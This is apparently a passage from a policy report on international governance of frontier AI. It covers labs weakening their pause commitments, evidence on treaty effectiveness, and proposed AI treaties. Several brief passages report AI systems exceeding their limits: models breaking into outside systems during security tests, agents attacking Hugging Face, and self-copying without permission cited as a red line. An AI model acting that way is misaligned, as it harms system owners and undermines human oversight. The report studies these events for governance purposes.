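Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with published goals for improving safety, and it grades itself on them. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report. These changes make the company more transparent, and a company that expects to break a promise does better to say so in advance than to break it quietly. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. If every company may relax its commitments when another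 does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

As Downs and colleagues would predict, companies first backed away from the promises that would constrain them most, while maintaining or expanding their reporting. The Seoul text still contains the pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control, but no summit body exists to check whether the companies' new policies comply with it.

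Companies sometimes keep a position even when it costs them business. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in 2026 after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military use since 2024. The Seoul and New Delhi commitments contain no rule on military use.

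### What changed the labs' conduct in 2026

| Change | Most likely main cause | Role of international bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | Competition and slow federal action | None could question the change |
| Five labs publish fuller frameworks (by June) | Legal deadlines in the EU and American states | Indirect, through the Seoul commitments |
| Anthropic withdraws models and OpenAI limits one (from June) | The US government | None documented |
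| Anthropic delays training (November) | The company's own judgement, perhaps under public pressure | None documented |
| OpenAI proposes agreed limits (November) | Unclear | None documented |

Anthropic's Mythos model had found software flaws and written working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June the company released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's newest model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The legal publication Lawfare reports that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and could restore them on 1 July.

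The models' abilities alarmed officials, and domestic law gave them a way to act. The UN panel published its first report only on the day the models returned, and the summits had no procedure for dealing with a particular model. Four months after rejecting global governance of AI in New Delhi, the American government interfered with a lab's business more directly than any of the international bodies could. It did not need the company's safety framework, because officials can apply export controls, which are much older than frontier AI, without showing that a company broke a promise.

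The cause of Anthropic's training delay is less obvious. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No known law or court order required the delay. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, although Anthropic had disclosed between July and September that its models had broken into outside systems during four security tests. Those break-ins may have influenced the company's view of its precautions without being the immediate reason for the delay.

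Public pressure may also have prompted the change to the training schedule. Twelve days before the announcement, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which gathered more than a thousand signatures within a week. The timing fits, but a company would normally plan such a change more than twelve days ahead.

The delay shows that a lab can restrain itself without a binding promise. However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The 2023 promise was also supposed to create an expectation for the next model, which a voluntary delay does not do.

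On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The idea had been developing for months, and by the summer both companies had endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if companies in several countries, including China, did so under terms that others could verify. The Future of Life Institute observed that neither company had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

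Incidents and lawsuits may have made OpenAI more interested in common rules. California had sued the company two weeks earlier over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging inadequate safeguards. The earlier lawsuits over suicides concerned chatbots' effects on their users, which a limit on advanced capabilities would do little to address. In September, however, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Fear of such claims could keep companies from agreeing on limits even if they all wanted them, unless governments gave them legal protection.

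The proposal also needs a measurement that rivals would trust. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures but warned that the measure would be easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs could exchange such figures, but someone would have to test the models to confirm them. The OECD currently checks little more than whether the links in a company's report work.

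## Why some bodies raised ambition and others stalled

Legislators turned the AI companies' safety frameworks into law, while the companies' promises to pause weakened. The older regimes have similarly mixed records, and someone who looks at only one can defend almost any theory of why treaty bodies succeed. The history of the ozone treaty suggests that trade limits work, while the history of the torture convention suggests that patient questioning does. Evidence from many treaties can help test both explanations.

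### What the broadest study found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the largest such study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman and Poirier had both worked on the 2019 tobacco study. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among three or more countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier.

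*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. In these other fields, only one of the four design features examined, enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. These procedures are the main tools of non-binding bodies, so the finding, if right, counts against such bodies.

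The 82 studies measured very different things, so the team converted each estimate into a Z-statistic by dividing it by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. For example, if one study finds that a treaty reduced child labour by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and another finds that a treaty raised imports by 30 percent, with a standard error of 15, both have a Z-statistic of 2. The team pooled these scores by field, then used meta-regression, which treats each earlier study's result as an observation, to see which kinds of treaty had higher scores.

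Treaties had the largest effects in studies that measured from signing, while studies of ratification found much smaller effects and studies of entry into force found none, as Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers infer that treaties work mainly through socialization. During negotiations, officials meet, campaigners organize and newspapers pay attention, so governments learn what others expect of them. This part of the study is more encouraging for non-binding bodies, because a regular conference can bring back some of that attention.

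### How far to trust it

A Z-statistic shows how clearly a study detected an effect, which is different from how large the effect was. With four times as many observations, the imports study would have about half the standard error and a Z-statistic of 4, even if the estimated growth in imports stayed the same. Economists often study trade with yearly data on every pair of countries, so their studies have far more observations than studies of national human rights scores do. Trade treaties may have done well partly because researchers can measure trade so precisely.

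Coverage is also uneven. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and the team analysed only the 53 that other researchers had chosen to evaluate quantitatively. An average for environmental treaties combines the ozone regime with agreements that governments barely carried out. The outcomes also differ in kind, since a treaty can change laws without changing the final result. In their tobacco study, Hoffman and colleagues similarly accepted that the convention's policies reduce smoking where governments apply them, but asked whether the treaty itself had made a difference.

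The finding on enforcement depends on how enforcement is defined. The published study defined it as a possible sanction or other specific consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published in advance, also listed "naming and shaming", which many non-binding bodies rely on, as an example of enforcement. The narrower definition is clearer, but the contrast between enforcement and transparency might have looked different with the wider one.

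Governments also choose which treaties include sanctions. They may accept sanctions only where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or they may add sanctions mainly to demanding treaties that tempt them to cheat, as Downs and colleagues would expect, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. Sanctions are rare outside trade and finance, so a few unusual treaties could change the result in either direction.

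Selection of this kind doesn't rule out a real effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argues that a treaty can attract governments that were already willing to comply and still hold them to their promise later, when they would rather break it.

The results on enforcement and timing are hard to reconcile, because a treaty's sanctions cannot apply until it enters into force, yet the effects were largest at signing. Governments may act early because they expect sanctions, or perhaps only governments serious about complying agree to them. The method could also explain part of the timing result. If a government signs a treaty, changes its law a year later and ratifies two years after that, a study that measures change from ratification onward will count the new law in the baseline and find no change.

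Later work using a different method reached an equally sceptical conclusion about goals with no legal force. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) reviewed 696 environmental agreements and found 93 that relied on a specific, ambitious and non-binding goal. Excluding small local problems left eight issues to examine. In five of them, including fisheries, desertification and smoke from forest fires in Southeast Asia, the paper found no costly policy change that the goal could have caused. It traced the decisions step by step in the other three and could rule out any influence from the goal in all but two, ozone and acid rain.

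Even the European agreement on acid rain is a doubtful success. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1979, but by the time it took effect in 1983, most West European countries had already committed themselves to large emission cuts. Britain, the largest polluter, held out until the second half of the 1980s. By then it had North Sea gas, clearer scientific evidence and a Green Party that won 15 percent of the vote in the 1989 European elections. Benveniste and colleagues conclude that the convention's goal played at most a marginal part in the cuts.

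But they study the wording of goals, which is only part of what a treaty body produces. For ozone, one rival explanation they give is the work of the protocol's technology panel, which was itself a non-binding body.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, domestic users are people inside a country who can use a body's findings or standards. The last column gives the number of years from a framework convention to its first binding protocol. The older regimes come first, ordered roughly by how much they changed laws or conduct.

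| Regime | Decision rule | Can outsiders observe conduct? | Who pays for lagging | Firms that matter | Substitutes | Domestic users | Funding | Years to first protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Consensus, with a vote as last resort | Mostly, including from the air | Non-members, through lost trade | Fewer than 30 producers | Within a few years | Strong in rich countries | Dedicated fund | 2 |
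| Money laundering | Consensus of 39 members | Laws yes, crime hardly | Listed countries and their banks | Thousands of banks | Not relevant | Banks that want off the list | Advice and training | No treaty |
| Tobacco | Consensus | Yes, for packs and laws | Nobody | A few multinationals and state monopolies | Disputed | Health ministries, campaigners | Modest | 9 |
| Human rights | Experts decide, without a state veto | Partly | Nobody abroad | None | Not relevant | Strong in new democracies | Shrinking | Treaties bind from the start |
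| Climate | Consensus | Yes, for emissions | Nobody | Very many | Cheap for electricity, less so elsewhere | Strong where courts are free | Large but disputed | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Barely, for software | Nobody | Many | Piloted drones, easier to jam | Campaigners, few courts | Ten meeting days a year to 2026 | None after 12 years of talks |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Not yet set | Laws yes, labs little | Nobody | A handful | Unclear | Potentially European courts | Tight | None since 2024 |
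| UN panel and Dialogue | Experts and co-chairs write the texts | Little | Nobody | A handful | Unclear | Few so far | UN budget and donations | No treaty |
| AI summits | Each participant signs or declines | Policies yes, practice little | Nobody | About twenty signatories | Unclear | Legislators in a few places | Host pays | No treaty |

Nine cases are too few to separate eight possible causes, especially when the ozone regime has a favourable entry in almost every column of the table. The table is more useful for ruling out explanations, such as speed. The climate regime took four years less than the tobacco regime to reach its first protocol, but the Kyoto Protocol's targets soon covered only a small share of world emissions. The tobacco guidelines, by contrast, spread into national law before any tobacco protocol existed.

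### What laggards lose

Regimes changed companies and laws fastest when laggards lost trade or banking business. Oil tankers fit this pattern. A 1973 convention set the goal of ending deliberate oil pollution at sea. In 1977 President Carter threatened to require expensive equipment on every tanker that entered American ports. The next year governments agreed on common equipment rules, and almost all tanker owners obeyed them.

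Few regimes can copy this. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise tariffs on that country alone. If it misses an emissions target, they could retaliate by emitting more, but that would harm everyone, including themselves. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* argues that such untargeted retaliation can sustain only agreements that are shallow or have few members. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had a formal enforcement mechanism, possibly because trading partners can often retaliate without one.

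Human rights treaties offer even less leverage. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives this as the reason they rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints. The ozone negotiators found a way around this problem. No country could be denied a healthier atmosphere, so they tied that benefit to trade in ozone-depleting chemicals, which members could withhold from outsiders.

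Tobacco fits worst. No government loses anything abroad by ignoring the guidelines, yet smoking bans and picture warnings spread, and the guidelines helped governments in court. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the convention as "of paramount importance" to Uruguay's defence against Philip Morris. The convention did help, but that description is probably too strong, since Uruguay might have won without it.

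This is probably because a country that reduces smoking keeps most of the benefit, whatever its neighbours do. Its health ministry needs evidence and legal arguments to use against companies, and a non-binding body can supply both. Consequences for countries that lag behind matter more when restraint mainly helps others or gives rivals an advantage.

### Observation and review

The tanker rules also show the value of regulating conduct that outsiders can see. An inspector in port can check whether a ship has separate tanks for ballast, the seawater that steadies an empty tanker, but can hardly check what the crew pumps out at sea. Owners installed the tanks, but crews kept discharging more oil than the rules allowed. This comparison is more informative than most comparisons between regimes because both rules applied to the same industry under the same treaty.

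Nearly every country reports under the Paris Agreement, but pledges still fall short of the temperature goal. Reports change conduct only if someone can act on them, such as a port authority, a bank or a judge.

Countries can also fail to meet a duty to report. By 2010 more than 100 of the 186 parties to the International Plant Protection Convention had not begun to report, according to Benveniste and colleagues. Countries do file yearly self-assessments of their readiness for epidemics, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question the scores because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluations can check these scores, but they are voluntary and few countries use them.

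Unused procedures may explain why the 2022 study found no benefit from transparency, while Creamer and Simmons found a modest one from repeated human rights reviews. The 2022 study looked at whether a treaty contained a transparency procedure, whereas Creamer and Simmons looked at how often each country had gone through review. If many countries file late or never, the average effect of having a procedure could be close to zero even if going through it helps.

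### Vetoes and small groups

The important difference between the bodies that raised ambition and those that stalled is who holds the veto. In the stalled talks on autonomous weapons, which run by consensus, Russia and the United States could block rules on their own weapons. Most of the countries that FATF lists have no seat among the members that decide. A consensus rule does not always cause stagnation, since the tobacco guidelines and every adjustment to the ozone treaty also passed by consensus. In the ozone case, countries that lagged knew that the others could call a vote.

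The 2022 study found that treaties tended to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text to satisfy everyone, and that small groups may consist of countries that already agree. They also report that treaties from economic organizations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. The influence of the organization is hard to separate from that of the subject matter, since economic organizations mostly negotiate about economics.

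Ozone is again an exception, because every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Only twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the first day, but the fund and trade limits brought in most of the rest.

### Companies, substitutes and money

When an industry has few firms, a regime is easier to monitor, but the opposition can also be better organized. Few companies made CFCs or cigarettes, but DuPont could earn money from substitutes and eventually supported limits, while Philip Morris sued. Whether companies can profit under a rule seems to matter more than how many there are.

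*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) reviews 147 articles from a journal on environmental treaties. Some of this research calls a problem "benign" when countries want the same thing and "malign" when their interests conflict, and classes ozone as benign for the European Community. That classification is easier to make in hindsight, because the Community wanted only weak limits in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol itself helped make substitutes profitable. Negotiators can sometimes make a malign problem more benign.

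The evidence on funding comes mostly from the ozone regime, which China and India joined soon after members created the fund. Rich countries have given poorer ones far more money for climate projects than they paid into the ozone fund, but achieved less. Money probably helps most when it is tied to a specific duty, as it is in the ozone fund.

### People who use the findings

In most of the cases without sanctions, any effect came through people within the country, such as Chilean deputies, Dutch judges and Australian health officials. Similarly, the only routes Benveniste and colleagues found plausible relied on campaigners who pressed a reluctant government or strengthened a willing one. In 1988, for example, British groups called for boycotts of spray cans. The following March, the government, which had resisted a CFC phase-out, hosted a conference on saving the ozone layer.

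A standard has little effect if nobody takes it up. In 2010 the WHO adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from poorer countries with severe shortages. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined its effect in four high-income countries. After eleven months, and again after four years, most of the officials and experts interviewed reported no significant policy changes resulting from the code. According to earlier research that the study draws on, voluntary codes need incentives that suit the participants, institutions that promote compliance, and groups with the resources to campaign.

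Climate change is a hard case for this explanation too, because its campaigners are the most active of all. They have won stronger targets in Dutch and German courts, but those rulings don't bind other countries, such as China. Domestic groups can change a regime's results one country at a time, and they are weakest in some of the countries that matter most.

### Whether weak bodies do harm

Critics say that weak bodies give governments cover for doing nothing, and also that they take the place of stronger agreements. There is very direct evidence that some governments want cover. In 1977, during the talks that led to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the British defence negotiator David Hughes-Morgan wrote that the ideal was to be "thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while making sure the work went nowhere. The only weapon the original treaty banned outright was a bomb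 whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and reportedly no country had one.

Some statistical evidence also supports the charge. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty in the 2022 study, and was linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards. But nearly every country joined within a decade, which leaves researchers few non-members for comparison, and closer monitoring can make abuse appear to rise. The association is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence that the treaty caused the harm.

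A critic who claims that a weak agreement displaced a stronger one has to show that governments would have accepted the stronger one. The Cairo Review's *COP27* calls the climate conferences "empty institutions" and contrasts them with the Kyoto Protocol's required cuts. Yet the largest emitters had refused binding cuts before the Paris Agreement existed, so the agreement can't have displaced much. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with students found that reviewing pledges did not reduce contributions, but it doesn't test displacement because the players had no binding alternative to abandon.

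Displacement is more plausible in two other cases. Glantz found that voluntary agreements with tobacco companies slowed laws on warning labels. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have spent twelve years in a forum where their opponents hold a veto, although some of them might not have joined a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

Weak agreements have also led to stronger ones. Both sides regarded the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as largely symbolic when they signed it, and a binding protocol followed two years later. Because the 1996 landmine rules were weak, governments negotiated a ban outside the UN. In AI, voluntary safety frameworks preceded the laws that now require them. A weak agreement seems most likely to do harm when its supporters treat it as sufficient, or when the companies it concerns offer it in place of a law.

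Poirier and Hoffman go further and argue that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. Their study can't establish that, because nobody measured what the diplomats would have achieved by spending that time on other work.

### Conditions for a ratchet

The ranking below is based on the strength of the evidence for each condition, with the most weight given to conditions supported by more than one regime and more than one research method. A low-ranked condition may still be important.

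| Rank | Condition | Best evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Others can withhold something valuable from a laggard alone | The 2022 study, ozone trade limits, financial listing, tanker rules | Tobacco laws spread without it |
| 2 | People at home can use the findings in courts, parliaments or the press | Human rights reviews, climate rulings, tobacco cases | Little effect in stable autocracies |
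| 3 | The duty is specific and outsiders can check it | Tanker equipment against oil discharges, tobacco warnings against taxes | Other causes differ too, such as American pressure and the role of finance ministries |
| 4 | Companies can do business profitably under the rule | CFC substitutes, cheap solar power | Costs often fall for reasons unrelated to the treaty |
| 5 | Reviews recur often and examine each state | Studies of two human rights treaties | One research team, and the 2022 study found no benefit from oversight |
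| 6 | Those whom a rule would restrict can't veto it | Ozone adjustments, FATF, the stalled weapons talks | Tobacco guidelines passed by consensus |
| 7 | Money helps states that could not otherwise comply | The ozone fund | Mostly a single case |

A regime can progress without all seven. Tobacco control lacked the first but had the second and, for warnings and smoking bans, the third. None of the top three requires a body to issue binding decisions itself. National governments imposed the ozone trade limits, private banks made it costly to be on FATF's list, and domestic courts ordered the emissions cuts. The expert panels, evaluators and conferences supplied standards that others had the power to apply.

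## Proposed framework conventions for advanced AI

Several groups of researchers have designed treaties that would give an AI body some of these advantages from the start. No government is negotiating any of them, but the designs are detailed enough to compare with the older regimes.

### A broad convention with some firm duties

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) asked whether a framework convention would suit AI better than a separate treaty for each problem. Their main argument for a convention is political. On current trends, they expected the United States and its allies to write a treaty on model safety, and China and much of the global South to write another with strong duties to share AI's benefits. Both sides could instead sign a single convention that covered both subjects in vague terms, then settle the details in protocols. Rival groupings have since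 begun to form, and Asia Times (2026) reports that China's new AI partners are mostly from the global South.

Their other argument is about uncertainty and resembles the UN panel's "evidence dilemma". A detailed treaty written now could lock in early mistakes for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend.

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that framework conventions have drawbacks, including delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after its parent convention, and the first protocol on biodiversity took effect after ten. Only the Montreal Protocol was quick, taking four months. States may also ratify a vague convention and then refuse the protocols that would give it content. Legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, says that governments tend to choose a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so the next negotiation is likely to be difficult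 too.

They therefore recommend a hybrid. It would set firm duties where states already agree, with checks from the first day, and general commitments elsewhere. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

The hybrid depends on finding issues on which states agree. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and suggest a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods or might pursue the wrong goals. But governments that support these resolutions have not necessarily agreed to a ban, and companies already sell agents that finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. A duty to negotiate is also weaker than it looks, since states can fulfil it for years without agreeing on anything.

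### A protocol with four levels of risk

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian research centre CIGI, proposes a convention with three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and giving all countries a say in decisions about AI's future. It lists nine possible protocols and proposes starting with one on public safety.

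| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until safeguards improve |

A council of governments would set the boundaries between these levels, and a scientific commission would estimate where each type of system falls. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

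Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest borrowing limits from other dangerous industries. For nuclear plants, the chance of severe damage to the reactor core must typically stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the council applied the same limit to the chance that an AI system causes a global catastrophe, and the commission's estimates for a planned model ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the company would not get a licence, because the paper recommends relying on the most cautious estimates.

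That range is optimistic. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating records, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from an untrained model to within a factor of a hundred, so decisions would depend heavily on which experts sat on the commission. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that the methods are at an early stage. The joint laboratory is an even harder demand, because the United States would have to stop its companies from building their most valuable products and share the work with China.

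A group with many Chinese members has proposed putting the UN at the centre instead. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They object to export controls as a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. To show urgency, they cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD database that draws on news reports, so part of the rise probably reflects greater press attention.

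### The case for binding, verified limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, considers such schemes too weak. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes MIRI's draft treaty.

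Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

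The coalition would check compliance by tracking the expensive, specialized chips that frontier developers need by the thousand. Governments would find them through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply far beyond the largest labs.

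Developers could still make progress with better algorithms, so the treaty would also restrict some research. This restriction is much harder to verify, because a researcher can work out an idea without a data centre.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that a ban would have drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the possible leak of secrets to inspectors, because they regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as intolerable. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high has good reason to reject a convention whose first protocol might take ten years, but someone who thinks the danger is much smaller or more distant will find the ban's drawbacks far too great. Evidence from earlier treaties can't settle that disagreement.

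### The red lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was less detailed but included a deadline. More than 200 public figures launched it during the UN General Assembly's September 2025 session, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement. They left the list to governments but gave examples, such as controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission.

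By 5 December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement, and no negotiations could produce one in time. The November conference on autonomous weapons had put off the question of a binding text. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders the same month, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Maria Ressa, who announced the call at the UN, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, now chair the UN's scientific panel, which has no mandate to recommend policy.

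The call's timetable was plausible. Governments completed the landmine ban in fourteen months, slightly less than the call allowed, but they did so without the United States, Russia and China. Red lines for frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, which build most of it.

### How an agreement would end

A government may hesitate to accept a limit if it doesn't know when the limit will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for a proposed treaty in which the NATO countries and China would cap the computing power used in training. None of the earlier treaties in the study specifies the conditions under which its restrictions would become unnecessary. They mostly cover what happens if a state wants to leave early.

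Finke compares several conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is the most accurate test, but experts disagree about how to measure it. A period without serious incidents is weak evidence, because models built under the cap may reveal little about the larger ones that would follow. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

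Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it.

The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice of withdrawal, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. A short period makes joining less risky but gives the remaining members little time to react when a rival leaves.

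The rule for extending the agreement may be a bigger problem. One state can block a new limit in the talks on autonomous weapons, but under Finke's plan one state could apparently end an existing limit by refusing to extend it. Finke mentions an alternative that would require only some members to agree to an extension.

### Speed

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, quarterly sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/9) over *m* months. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to visit every data centre above a certain size, and one quarter's chips would fill ten centres of that size when the treaty begins.

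| Time since governments set the threshold | Growth in computing power sold | Data centres of that size that one quarter's chips could fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 |
| 1 year (the next annual meeting) | 2.5-fold | 25 |
| 18 months (an annual meeting, then six months' notice of a change) | 4-fold | 40 |
| 2 years (one reporting period) | 6-fold | About 60 |
| 5 years (one cycle of climate pledges) | 100-fold | About 1,000 |

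The trend may slow, and chip sales are only a rough guide to what models can do. But an inspectorate sized correctly at the start would be far too small after five years. Even the ozone treaty's method of tightening limits, which was fast for its time, could leave a threshold out of date by a factor of four.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. They let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, so a dangerous model might soon fall below the threshold. Inspectors with too many sites to check would want a higher threshold, while people worried about small but dangerous models would want a lower one. Governments therefore can't rely on an automatic formula, such as doubling the threshold every nine months, because someone has to judge which problem is worse at the time.

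Annual meetings are probably frequent enough for reviewing principles and each country's conduct, but not for setting figures. A convention could put the figures in an annex and let a technical committee revise them every few months. Each change would take effect on a set date unless enough states objected. Shipping treaties use a similar procedure. The committee could also meet within days of a serious incident.

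Under such a design, the figures should not have to wait for a first protocol, which took nine years for the tobacco convention. If chip sales somehow kept growing at the same rate for that long, they would increase about 4,000-fold.

### Secrecy, military value and two rivals

Scientists detected illegal CFC production by measuring the air, but satellite photographs of a large data centre don't show what its chips are computing. Yet secrecy does little to keep ideas from rivals. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the American atomic bomb project, and concludes that rival AI teams would similarly stay close behind a leader. Inspectors under an AI treaty could thus lack access to labs that spies can still get into.

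Few companies develop frontier AI, so it is easy to decide which ones to inspect. But their models also have military uses, and a defence ministry that depends on such a model has reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

Rivalry makes restraint riskier. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going while the United States paused after one annual conference, the United States could lose its lead before the next.

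### The design features one by one

The studies of human rights committees are the best support for **annual review**, but those committees reviewed each country no more than once every few years, and yearly climate conferences have not prevented stagnation. An AI body could avoid the torture committee's backlog because so few countries have frontier developers that a small committee could question all of their governments every year. Nobody knows whether governments would change anything between annual reviews or resubmit the previous year's answers.

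The ozone treaty is the precedent for voting instead of consensus, at least as a last resort. An AI treaty could adapt its double majority by requiring one majority among the states with frontier developers and another among all other states. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would still have a veto. They might still accept majority votes on technical figures if new duties required their consent. No earlier regime shows whether a great power would accept even that for a technology it considers vital to its security.

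The ozone treaty's technology panel is the closest precedent for an **expert panel with access to models**. But no international body can test frontier models as Britain's AI institute does. Fears about trade secrets helped end the talks on biological weapons inspections. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. As an easier first step, national institutes could run the same tests at home and exchange the results.

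Governments have more experience with company reporting, but mostly with reports that nobody checks, such as those filed with the OECD. The anti-money-laundering regime, which sends evaluators to member countries, is a better model. An AI convention could oblige members to require company reports by law and to let outside evaluators compare a sample of them with the companies' records. Researchers don't yet know whether checked reports change conduct more than unchecked ones, and this arrangement would let them test it.

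**Consequences** have the strongest record, based on the ozone trade limits and the financial lists. Villalobos and Maas cite the 2022 study of treaties as showing that economic incentives make treaties more effective, but problems with the study's method make this finding less certain than they suggest. For AI, the obvious candidates are access to chips and markets. The American government already restricts chip sales to China, but as part of a rivalry and not as a penalty for unsafe conduct, so China has little reason to believe that better conduct would end the restrictions. The threat may also be becoming less effective. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes a lack of Chinese orders for the best Nvidia chip China may buy, because China is trying to develop its own.

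Chip controls would not restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. Restricting market access is more promising, since American labs want customers in Europe and Asia. Governments of several large markets could require every developer to pass the same safety tests before selling a model there. They would have to stay united under American pressure, and no regime has yet tied market access to the safety of frontier models.

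The tobacco convention is the only one of these regimes with strict rules on industry influence, and the evidence on tobacco laws doesn't separate the effect of these rules from that of the rest of the convention. Copying them in full would be a mistake for AI, because companies hold much of the necessary knowledge. An AI body could take evidence from company engineers but keep them off the committee that sets thresholds, and publish a record of every meeting. Such rules are not standard practice today. The World Internet Conference's proposal, for example, has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax.

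### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

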